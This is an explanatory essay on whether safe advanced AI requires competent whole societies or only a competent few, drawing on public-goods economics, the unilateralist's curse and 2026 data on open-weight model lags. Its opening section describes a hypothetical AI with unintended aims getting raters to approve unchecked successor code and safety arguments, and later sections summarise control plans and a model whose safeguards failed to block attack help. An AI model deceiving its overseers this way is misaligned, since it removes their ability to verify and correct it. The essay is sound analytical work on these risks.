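# Whether safe AI needs a competent society or only a competent few

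## What the question asks and what the answer depends on

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about who must act competently for it to be safe. Advanced AI here means systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Some think whole societies must handle it competently, including governments, companies, the press and voters. Others think a small number of competent people in AI laboratories and government offices could be enough, even if everyone else handles it badly. Which view people hold affects how they use their money and careers. Someone who trusts in the few will try to get careful people hired at the leading companies, while someone who does not will spend more effort on laws, treaties and public understanding.

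### What could go wrong, and how much has to go right

One fear is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Developers steer today's models partly by having people rate the models' answers and training the models to produce more of what the raters liked. That works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a future system writes hundreds of thousands of lines of code for its own successor, along with an argument that the successor is safe. Human raters could not check the code or the argument, so they might approve both even if the system had unintended aims.

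People disagree about how bad this could be. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, is among the most pessimistic. MIRI's *The Problem* gives human extinction as the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI (AI more capable than any human) with methods anything like today's.

The other fear is misuse, where people deliberately use a capable system to cause harm, for example to build weapons or seize power, and the system does what they ask. Solving misalignment does nothing to prevent misuse and could even make it easier, since an obedient system would also follow instructions from people who intend harm.

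Pessimists argue that a good outcome needs many separate things to go right. Researchers have to find an alignment method that works. The leading developer needs enough time to apply it. Its managers have to tell a real solution from a fake one, under deadline pressure and while their experts disagree. Its staff must not leak the technology or take it to a rival, and governments must not blunder in the meantime. Suppose there are ten such requirements and each has an 80% chance of being met. If they are independent, the chance of meeting all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%.

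The 11% figure assumes that the ten requirements are independent, but a society that meets one is more likely to meet the others. If all ten always succeeded or failed together, the chance of meeting them all would be 80%. Pessimists accept this, but they reply that the requirements are linked by the society's general competence, which they rate low, citing the early handling of Covid-19. Optimists cite the same episode because the United States went from ignoring the virus to locking down within weeks.

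Meeting one requirement well can also reduce the need for others. With a good enough technical method, it would matter less whether rival companies cooperate or ministers understand the subject. Anyone who thinks a competent few could be enough is relying on this.

### Adequate and inadequate societies

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), a book about when a person can expect to do better than established institutions, MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced terms for describing a society's general competence. He calls part of a society adequate at a task, at a given price, when no obvious improvement remains available at that price. For example, a health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if people already use every obvious way to save that many lives for that amount. Adequacy depends on both what society gets and what it pays, so a society can be adequate at one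 thing and inadequate at another.

The book's opening chapter, *Inadequacy and Modesty*, uses the Bank of Japan as its example. In Yudkowsky's telling, the bank created too little money, which cost the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. Well-known economists had published the diagnosis and the Japanese government had pressed the bank to change course, but it refused. Yudkowsky argues that such a mistake can persist without anyone being stupid or passing up a reward. Only the bank could change the money supply, and its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew. Outsiders who saw the mistake could not profit from it, because share prices already reflected the bad policy.

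In 2013 a new governor of the Bank of Japan, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply under pressure from the prime minister, Shinzo Abe. Yudkowsky reports that real output had been falling and then grew by 2.3%. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked the official statistics and found that output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the slump of the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, with no clear break in the trend after Kuroda took over. Japan also saw no substantial, lasting inflation until 2022, although the bank was aiming at 2%. Barnett does not defend the old policy, but his figures undermine one of the book's two main anecdotes about an outsider knowing better than the experts. This does not affect the reasoning about incentives, which explains how a mistake could last and does not depend on what output did in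 2013.

Another of the book's models bears more directly on what a few good people can do. In this model, one person in the right place can often repair a system with one broken part, but usually not a system with two. Suppose academics chase citations, their funders chase prestige, and a project that would save many lives cheaply would earn neither. If only the academics have the wrong incentive, a single researcher who cares about saving lives can fix the problem, because the funders will gladly pay for the work. If the funders have the wrong incentive too, that researcher cannot get funding, and a well-meaning funder cannot find a researcher.

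Clever people can therefore work in foolish institutions. In a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky writes that systems mostly end up "dumber than the people in them", so the brilliance of a company's staff is weak evidence about how the company will behave. In the same chapter, he warns against being too quick to blame a system's failures on people not caring. Parental indifference is a poor explanation for a failure to treat sick infants, for example, because some parents drove for hours every month to a Boston hospital to buy a treatment that was illegal to sell across state lines.

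Applied to AI, civilizational adequacy means how reliably a society as a whole notices a serious problem and does what is needed about it. Under the book's definition, adequacy is a matter of degree, and a good record in one area, such as aviation safety, would not show how well a society will handle AI.

### What the few would have to replace

A competent minority is a small set of people in AI companies, government and research who understand the danger and know what to do about it. A key actor is a person or organisation whose decision alone can change whether, when or how a developer builds or releases a dangerous AI system. The two groups need not overlap. An engineer may understand the danger but have no power to delay a release, while a chief executive who has that power may think the danger is nonsense. The physicists of the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb but did not control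 it. The groups did overlap at Asilomar in 1975, where the biologists who met could restrain their own experiments.

Substitution happens when the minority's competence produces a safe outcome that would otherwise require competence across society. This is possible only if the minority's members are key actors or have leverage over them. Leverage is how much a small group can change other people's decisions.

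Discussions of the subject often fail to distinguish three claims about a competent minority. The minority is necessary if the outcome is almost certainly bad without it. It is helpful if a safe outcome is more likely with it than without it. It is sufficient if a safe outcome is very likely with it even when the rest of society performs badly. The claim that the minority is sufficient is therefore about how high the chance of safety is, rather than whether the minority raises it.

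A competent minority could make a safe outcome much more likely without being enough to ensure it. If it raised the chance from 10% to 30%, it would be well worth funding, but there would still be a 70% chance of failure. Evidence that an engineer or official once prevented an accident supports the claim that such people help, but to support the claim that they are enough, we would also need to know what everyone else was doing at the time.

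The Bank of Japan is a smaller example of the same gap between controlling a decision and controlling its consequences. A handful of people controlled the money supply, so policy could not change without them. They then adopted the policy that the critics wanted, but the promised result is hard to find in Barnett's figures.

### The four premises

The claim that a competent minority is sufficient rests on four premises:

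1. The decisions that matter lie in few hands, and stay there for long enough.
2. Those few people are competent, or can become so.
3. They can act on their judgement despite their superiors and their rivals.
4. Nothing essential remains for the rest of society to do.

How long the few need to stay in control depends on what they have to do. A few months might be enough to make one good decision about one system. But if they have to keep everyone else from getting dangerous systems, they need to stay in control for as long as the danger lasts.

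Officials and executives may need less expertise than the word "competence" suggests. *Living in an Inadequate World* argues that it takes far less work to identify the right expert in an existing dispute than to make an original contribution to a healthy field, much as it is easier to guess which of four runners will win a long race than to win it. A minister would need to know which experts to believe, not how to align an AI system. Yudkowsky adds that this is still hard, and that many people who look for experts outside the mainstream end up trusting faith healers. Relying on experts also presupposes that one of them has the answer, and on MIRI's account of the field's present understanding, none does.

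The premise about freedom to act has two parts because it covers two different obstacles. Superiors can overrule or dismiss a careful employee. Rival companies create race pressure, the incentive to cut safety work because someone else may get there first, and a company faces this pressure even when everyone inside it agrees with the safety team.

The premise about what remains for everyone else is easy to overlook because it concerns the task rather than the few. Even if the few controlled the most capable systems, understood them and were free to act, the outcome could still depend on work that only many other people can do.

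A competent minority is sufficient only if all four premises are true, so nobody should be more confident that it is sufficient than they are in the least certain premise. An argument against any one premise counts against sufficiency, but doesn't settle whether the minority helps or by how much.

### Three answers

The case that a competent few suffice usually assumes that researchers have learned to build AI systems that reliably do what their builders want. The first people to have such systems would mostly be researchers at large laboratories. Few of them want a catastrophe, and they could use the systems to stop others from causing one. A strong version of the case relies on a single careful project reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level ability across the board, before everyone else. A critic in the discussion around *You're allowed to care about things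 besides AI safety* calls this idea "One Winning AGI Project" and blames it for producing OpenAI. The critic thinks it appeals mainly to people who expect AGI to arrive soon, to improve itself abruptly and to be misaligned unless someone intervenes. If even one of those expectations is wrong, the critic argues, more collaborative plans tend to work better and do less harm when they fail.

On the opposing view, many problems would remain even if alignment worked, and *Alignment is not all you need* lists them. Racing may push even safety-minded developers into unsafe releases. Whoever gets advanced AI first might gain permanent military, economic or political dominance. And if AI comes to generate all wealth, ordinary people lose the leverage that now gets them decent treatment. The problem of racing challenges the premise that the few can act on their judgement. The worries about dominance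 and wealth are more serious, because they would remain even if the few were perfectly free and perfectly skilled. Advocates of the first view can answer these worries only by trusting the people in charge to give up power that nobody could take from them.

An intermediate view is that a competent minority can gain time or improve the odds without settling the outcome. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagines a rushed AI company whose leadership disregards the risk of misalignment, but where ten employees take it seriously. They have little money or influence. Whatever they propose has to be cheap, use little computing power and be easy for colleagues to comply with, or the company will reverse it. They can still gather evidence of danger, put some safeguards in place and do alignment research. Shlegeris contrasts this with a regime in which every developer is cautious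 enough to make the overall risk minimal. He thinks competition will probably keep developers from holding themselves to that standard.

Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) sorts the possibilities by how much political will exists. With strong international cooperation, he envisages ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled rise in AI capability. If the United States government alone secures the time, he envisages one to three years. A leading company acting by itself would have only its lead over the next developer, which he puts at two to nine months. With the least political will, the work falls to a small team inside a company, with limited computing power and almost no institutional support. These durations are planning assumptions, not measurements, but they give a rough idea of how much time is lost by relying on fewer people. A single willing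 company would have less than a thirteenth of the time for safety work that strong international cooperation would allow.

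## When the best effort decides the outcome and when the worst does

Whether a competent few are enough depends on the task. One good laboratory can design a vaccine for the whole world, but even the most careful country cannot eradicate a disease that survives across the border.

### How separate efforts combine

Economists treat results like these as public goods. Nobody can shut others out of a public good, and one person's use leaves no less for the rest. Since people benefit whether or not they contribute, each has a reason to leave the work to others, which economists call free-riding.

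The traditional assumption was that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everybody contributes. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside it. Write x₁ to xₙ for the contributions of n people, and X for the amount that all of them get:

- Under the sum rule, X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. Cuts in air pollution work roughly like this.
- Under the weakest-link rule, X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). The sea comes in over the lowest stretch of a wall, however high the rest is.
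- Under the best-shot rule, X = max(x₁, …, xₙ). If several teams look for a cure, everyone ends up using the best one.

With contributions of 9, 5 and 1, society gets 15 under the sum rule, 1 under the weakest-link rule and 9 under the best-shot rule. If the strongest contributor goes from 9 to 12, society gains 3 under the sum and best-shot rules and nothing under the weakest-link rule.

Many tasks lie between the extremes. A threshold task succeeds if at least k of the n actors do their part. If k is 1, it is a best-effort task, which the most capable actor can complete for everyone. If k equals n, it is a weakest-link task, which fails if the least capable actor fails. The higher k is, the less a competent minority can do on behalf of the rest.

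Hirshleifer also found that people neglect best-shot goods more than ordinary ones, and weakest-link goods less. Someone who shirks on a weakest-link task lowers the result for themselves too, whereas on a best-shot task everyone can wait for somebody else to try. He used the weakest-link case to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on each person doing their duty. The best-shot case is a problem for relying on a competent few, because people are most tempted to leave a task to others when one actor could do it for everyone.

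In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett applied the same distinction to goods that countries supply. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives the example of a missile system for diverting an asteroid, where one country's effort would protect every country. Eradicating polio requires every country to act. Slowing climate change requires action from most of the large emitters, but it would make hardly any difference if Monaco did nothing. Barrett gives a separate chapter to mutual restraint, where states have to agree on what not to do.

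### Vaccines, herd immunity and smallpox

One competent actor is enough for a best-effort task, but that actor needs a reason to do it. Vaccine design is close to a pure best-effort task, because once one laboratory knows how to make a vaccine that works, the failures of the others do the public no harm. According to Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), the country that gains most from such a task has reason to do it alone if its own benefit exceeds the whole cost. The United States was in this position with the polio vaccine. No rich country is in this position for many tropical diseases, and in 2000 only 10% of research funds went to the 90% of the disease burden that fell on the world's poorest people.

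Herd immunity is a threshold task. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* starts from R₀, the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. If a share p of the population is immune, that number falls to (1 − p)R₀. The disease dies out once this is below 1, so p has to exceed 1 − 1/R₀. For polio, R₀ is about 6 and the threshold is about 83%. For measles, R₀ can be more than twice as large, which puts the threshold above 92%. A careful majority of that size can protect the careless remainder, but a careful tenth of the population would protect few people besides itself.

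In Barrett's model, people left to themselves will also stop short of the threshold if vaccination has any drawback for them, such as expense or side effects. Each new vaccination makes it a little safer to stay unvaccinated. Governments therefore have to push people to get vaccinated, even where everybody understands the disease.

Across countries, the rule changes because a disease is eradicated only when every country has reached the threshold. This requires min(p₁, …, p_N) ≥ 1 − 1/R₀, where p₁ to p_N are the immune shares in N countries. Botswana eliminated smallpox, but it then returned from South Africa. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977.

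By Hirshleifer's reasoning, free-riding should have been a minor problem for a weakest-link task like smallpox eradication. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, points out that some countries could not eliminate smallpox however much they wanted to, so others had to help them. That help should also have been easy to fund, since he puts the worldwide benefits at more than 400 times the cost (about 90 times in his earlier paper). Yet money was hard to find, and the World Health Organization's members approved the first budget by only two votes. According to the Center for Global Development, the United States recoups its total contributions every 26 days because it no longer vaccinates against smallpox or treats it.

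Smallpox shows that a capable minority can sometimes do part of the weakest link's work, both by paying for it and by finding a better method. Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, recalls that the campaign in West and Central Africa had five years to stop transmission in 20 countries. About eighteen months in, it switched from mass vaccination to finding and containing outbreaks, and it reached zero cases on time and under budget. The new method made each country's task easier, but the countries where smallpox was endemic still had to do much of the work and paid about $200 million, against $98 million from international donors. Such help doesn't always succeed. Caplan and Mamo (2024), in *The challenging concept of eradication*, use polio to show how a long and complicated campaign can wear out the commitment of funders, health workers and governments.

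### One crisis, several tasks

Covid-19 involved all of these rules. Designing a vaccine was a best-effort task, and a few companies and research groups managed it within a year. Making and delivering enough doses depended on the sum of many efforts. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, count critical medical supplies and fair vaccine distribution among the things the world under-provided. Getting people vaccinated looked like a threshold task, but the threshold kept changing because protection against infection faded and new variants got around it.

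Early warning about a new virus is a weakest-link task, since the warning has to come from wherever the outbreak starts. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), an earlier coronavirus disease, broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks it had spread around the world. The International Task Force on Global Public Goods chapter notes that the authorities had no legal duty to report it, because the rules then covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

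Anyone who cites Covid-19 as evidence of a society's general competence, high or low, should therefore say which of these tasks they mean.

### Five developers

Suppose five AI developers each build a dangerous system, and their chances of handling it safely are 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. These numbers are invented. If the five succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 8%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 minus the chance that all fail, or 99.93%.

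| | All five must succeed | At least three must succeed | One success is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 7.7% | 80% | 99.93% |
| Best raised from 0.95 to 0.99 | 8.0% | 81% | 99.99% |
| Worst raised from 0.3 to 0.9 | 23% | 94% | 99.99% |

Making the best developer almost perfect barely raises the overall chance of success when all five must succeed. If one success is enough, the weak developers hardly matter. The overall chance would still be 99.5% even if the three weakest had no chance at all.

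The table is a little unfair to the best developer, which improves by only 4 percentage points while the worst improves by 60. A fairer comparison gives each one extra percentage point. That point is worth about three times as much at the worst developer as at the best if all must succeed, whereas it is worth 14 times as much at the best if one success is enough. Someone deciding where to send a talented safety researcher would therefore want to know whether the task needs every developer to succeed or only one before asking which company is most careful.

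These figures assume that the developers succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely. Developers hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers and may rely on the same safety method. In the extreme case, whenever one developer succeeds, every better developer succeeds too. The chance that all five succeed, as the weakest-link task requires, then rises from 8% to 30%, which is the worst developer's chance. The chance that at least one succeeds, which is enough for the best-effort task, falls from 99.93% to 95%, which is the best developer's chance. Improving only the best developer still wouldn't help with the weakest-link task, because raising its chance to 99% would leave the chance that all five succeed at 30%.

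### When one mistaken actor is enough

A group can fail even when every member is competent and well-meaning, if any one of them can act without the others. Suppose releasing an AI system would be harmful, and each actor able to release it has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe and doing so. If n actors judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five actors and 64% for twenty.

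*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this problem. In its model, an initiative has a true value V, and each actor estimates V with a random error. Everyone wants the common good and acts only if the initiative looks worthwhile. If V is negative, harm follows only if someone overestimates it enough to act, but the highest estimate tends to rise with the number of actors. The most optimistic actor therefore decides the outcome, even if the average estimate is accurate. If the initiative is harmful by about the size of a typical error, four actors are enough to make the chance that someone acts about 50%. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 for hunting, when many other people could have done so and had not.

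The proposed remedy is a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can share evidence and reasoning, or each can demand a better case before going ahead. If the typical error has a size of 1 and the true values of initiatives vary by about as much, each of two actors should go ahead only if the value looks higher than 0.54, and each of four only if it looks higher than 1. Actors can also keep their own opinions but let a law or a majority vote, for instance, decide what they do. With five independent actors who are each wrong 5% of the time, a majority vote would approve the harmful release in about 0.1% of cases, compared with 23% if any one of them could go ahead alone.

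The vote helps only if the errors differ. If all five rely on one faulty safety test, they are wrong together 5% of the time, with or without a vote.

Conformity can also do harm, as Bostrom and colleagues admit. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was. A vote among the people with access to them would presumably have stopped him. A rule strict enough to prevent a reckless release could likewise silence an employee who wanted to publish evidence that a company's model was dangerous. The same difficulty arises when one refusal can block something good. If a treaty needs every signature, for example, the most pessimistic party decides whether it takes effect.

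Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg, and they doubt whether the vote should be limited to people able to act. People who think a project is harmful may never build the means to carry it out, which biases such a vote towards the project's supporters. A vote among frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their time) would exclude every researcher who avoided them because of the danger.

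### Which kind of task is AI safety?

Of the several kinds of task in AI safety, finding an alignment method looks like the best-effort one, because if one group found a method that worked, everyone could in principle use it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international Safety Project of this kind, with exceptional computing power, engineers and access to models. Hirshleifer's warning about waiting for others applies here. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same temptation among AI developers and states, who each gain from the others' spending on safety and would rather not pay. A leading developer may still have enough reason to fund the work itself, since a system it cannot control is a poor product.

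An alignment method is like a vaccine only if it also works on other people's systems. If each new design needs its own long investigation, one group's success saves the others less work. Blomquist and colleagues point out that states may also keep some safety research from their rivals because it makes systems more capable. Other safety work gives rivals little advantage. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange while competing for the same customers.

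Applying the method is a weakest-link task among all the developers whose systems could do irreparable harm. *Alignment is not all you need* warns that a developer in a hurry can badly implement even a public method that works. Ordinary safeguards already have a similar problem. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. This concern is separate from the pessimists' claim that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system, and both can be true.

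When the worst effort decides the outcome, a great deal depends on how many developers are at or near the frontier. If one company is years ahead, it may for a time be the only one, and the outcome then depends on its competence. But if five others can catch up within months, the outcome depends on the least competent of the six.

The weakest-link rule also applies to securing model weights, the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. A thief needs to break into only one company, and excellent security at one does not protect a rival's model. Some thefts matter more than others, though, because stealing an outdated model may do little damage. The worst loss would be the most capable of the poorly guarded models.

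Refraining from releasing a dangerous model is a case of Barrett's mutual restraint, and it is where the unilateralist's curse applies most directly. One developer can publish the model's weights, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. If MIRI is right about what present methods would lead to, developers have to refrain from building superintelligence as well as releasing it, and the best developer's care would make little difference.

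Restraint raises another problem because the economics of public goods assumes that people want the good in question. Anomaly criticises Barrett for applying the theory to cases such as bans on cloning, where people disagree. Blomquist and colleagues report a similar worry about AI, that poorer countries may see safety requirements as an obstacle to their own development. A government that refuses to hold back may be free-riding, or it may not think that holding back is worthwhile.

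Hardening society, which means making it less vulnerable to whatever dangerous systems do get out, involves a mixture of these cases. One programmer can write the repair for a software flaw, but each owner has to install it. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check who is ordering the genes of a deadly virus, but a malicious buyer will look for the one company that doesn't. Other defences work if most people take part. Some of these tasks don't fit the sum, minimum or maximum exactly, and economists have added intermediate types. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) analyses "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution matters most but the larger ones still count.

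### Could one safe system protect everyone?

The most important disagreement is whether a single success could make up for other people's failures. Suppose the most careful developer builds a safe system far more capable than any rival's. It might repair software faster than attackers could find flaws, design vaccines against engineered viruses, and detect dangerous AI projects early enough for people to stop them. AI safety would then be much more like diverting an asteroid than eradicating smallpox, and the chance of success in the five-developer example would shift from the values on the left of the table towards those on the right.

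For this to work, the protecting system has to arrive before the first disastrous failure and stay ahead of later ones. People also have to produce and use what it invents. A vaccine design protects nobody until factories make the vaccine and people agree to take it, and a software fix is useless on a computer whose owner doesn't install it. Much of the protection would depend on threshold and weakest-link tasks that the system could make easier, as the new method did in West Africa, but could not complete.

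A single safety effort could stop dangerous projects directly instead of relying on everyone to cooperate, but whoever ran it would need either other countries' permission or the power to overrule them. The smallpox campaign had permission because governments wanted the disease gone. A government that regards its AI programme as vital to its security is unlikely to welcome inspectors as readily. Overruling that government would require the kind of dominance that worries people who think alignment is not enough. Blomquist and colleagues accept that a great power pursuing its own interests might provide safety for everyone, but add that acting alone may push its rivals to race.

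Several developers may each hope to build the protecting system, and each will have to judge whether its own candidate is safe. Launching one that only seems safe is the kind of harmful act that the unilateralist's curse makes likely. If there are five candidates, all unsafe, and each developer has a 5% chance of misjudging its own, the chance that at least one is launched is again 23%. A single protector could make everyone else's mistakes matter less, but the developers would first have to agree that only one of them may launch, or at least that none will do so on its own judgement.

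## How few people control advanced AI, and for how long

Only a handful of organisations can build the most capable AI systems in 2026. This fits the first half of premise 1, that a few people make the decisions that matter. But the premise also requires this to remain true for as long as the danger lasts, and other developers are catching up with each of the leaders' new models within months.

### Who decides in 2026

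American companies have built every model at the frontier of AI since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field. Epoch ranks models by its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. Its May 2026 list includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 159, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155. The uncertainty ranges of these scores overlap. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 152. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it.

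Within a company, the decision to train or release a model usually rests with the chief executive, a few senior managers and the board, so one person's change of mind can matter a great deal. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta, published an essay in July 2024 in favour of open models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how Meta later backed away from that position. In April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark without publishing the weights. The Chinese company Baidu, by contrast, abandoned its commitment to closed models after its rival DeepSeek succeeded with an open one.

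Control over chips is at least as concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The American government restricts which chips may go to China. Chinese developers also have far less money to spend on them. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined.

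Few officials have authority over model releases, and their authority is patchy. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework for reviewing certain closed models for cyber risk, which reportedly does not cover open ones. In China, a signal from top leaders may matter more than any review. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* interprets a 2026 speech by Xi Jinping as strong support for keeping models open.

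Perhaps a few dozen executives, directors and officials could collectively halt frontier AI development tomorrow. Several of them are in China, and the group has never agreed to act together.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, compared with three months in its previous calculation, which covered 2023 to late 2025. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because an open-weight model counts as level if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of the re-estimates Epoch makes by resampling the benchmark results. If the open-weight model needed the higher score, the lag would be six months.

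In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers only hacking skills. It tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one five months older. The models also attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from few networks. Its tests of open-weight models from 2025 had shown lags of six to ten months, so the gap seemed to be closing.

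A newer figure gives less clear evidence on that point. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* records that in October 2026 Epoch put GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on its own cyber index.

| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models and the frontier, general index | 4 months (6 on a stricter rule) |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro and the frontier, cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
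| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and the closed frontier, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, from 2023 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |

All of these figures measure how long ago the leaders passed the level a follower has now reached, not how soon the follower will reach the leaders' present level. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had matched the models of February, but AISI warns that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the April jumps. Newer open-weight models are competitive, at least in commercial work. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and other multi-step tasks behind the rapid growth of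 Anthropic's revenue.

The gap between open and closed models is probably somewhat wider than public benchmarks suggest, because developers can tune their models to tests that everyone can see. *How far behind are open models?* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may come from outside hosting services that run open models badly. Leading companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with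 attacks.

Six months seems a fair estimate of the lag, within a range of four to about eight months.

### Cheaper training, copying and theft

Companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay within half a year of them partly because matching an existing model takes much less computing power than building the first of its kind. If the computing power needed to match a model falls by a factor of r each year, a developer with 1/g of the pioneer's computing power can match the pioneer's model after log(g)/log(r) years.

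The usual estimate of r is about 3, from data on the first stage of training between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it much higher for 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the study fits a line through the models that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. By this method, the computation required fell by a median factor of 16 a year across levels, and by a weighted average of 60. The author expects about 20 for the following year but would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 200.

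Catching up from a tenfold disadvantage takes about 25 months if r is 3, nine months if it is 20 and seven months if it is 60. Across the author's whole range, the wait is from five months to more than three years. One reader commenting on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* accepts that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, but thinks the headline estimate is too high.

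Followers can also train their own models on large numbers of answers from a leader's model, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have gathered 100 billion tokens (small pieces of text) this way, whereas about 4 billion were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones. Epoch guesses that distillation cuts a tenfold disadvantage severalfold without removing it. It doubts that the gap between American and Chinese models will narrow much in the next two or three years, because export controls limit China's access to chips. The leaders may also widen the gap by using their own AI systems to speed up research.

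The same few developers could therefore stay at the frontier for years while the ability to build any particular model spreads quickly. Whether this is a problem depends on what makes a model dangerous. If only the strongest system can do irreparable harm, or if the strongest can protect everyone from the rest, it is reassuring that the same developers stay ahead. But if any system above a certain level can do irreparable harm, it does not help much that the leaders have since built stronger ones. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers an extreme case, in which novices can afford to train a model that helps them make biological weapons shortly after the frontier companies first build one. Whether that could happen depends on how fast the software improves.

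Most people would not need to train a model themselves. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer matched frontier models from no more than a year earlier. Larger open models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the closed models. Open models are already widely used. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, although many users of American models never go through it.

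Theft could eliminate the lag between the leading developer and its rivals. Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can skip the research and training and needs only enough chips to run the model. In 2021 Yudkowsky worried about companies where 150 employees know the important ideas and every system administrator can reach the code. If he was right, the leading developer keeps its lead only as long as its security holds.

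### Yudkowsky's argument from the short lead

Yudkowsky had described in 2017 what an adequate AGI project would look like. By September 2021, in an online discussion with invited researchers, he doubted that even several good projects would be enough. His argument went roughly like this:

1. A careful company builds the first AGI. It sees that running the system at full power would kill everyone, so it holds back.
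2. Between three months and two years later, other developers can build one too, or intelligence services have stolen the code.
3. Some of the others may also hold back. Sooner or later one does not, because it expects a profit, or finds the technology exciting, and does not believe in the danger.
4. The careful company could prevent this only by using its own AGI to stop everyone else.
5. An AGI capable of that would be so powerful, and would have to work in such dangerous fields, that aligning it would take longer than the lead allows.

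In Yudkowsky's view, "a handful of socially coordinated projects" could not save the world, and neither could a few major governments unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. Another participant said this sounded like a failure of coordination. Yudkowsky answered that the world was never going to coordinate well enough to shut down its whole computing industry, and that the problem was technical at any plausible level of coordination.

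The second step has held up well, since every lag in the table above falls within his range. The third step is a version of the unilateralist's curse. Most of the disagreement is about the fifth step, which no measurement of today's models can settle.

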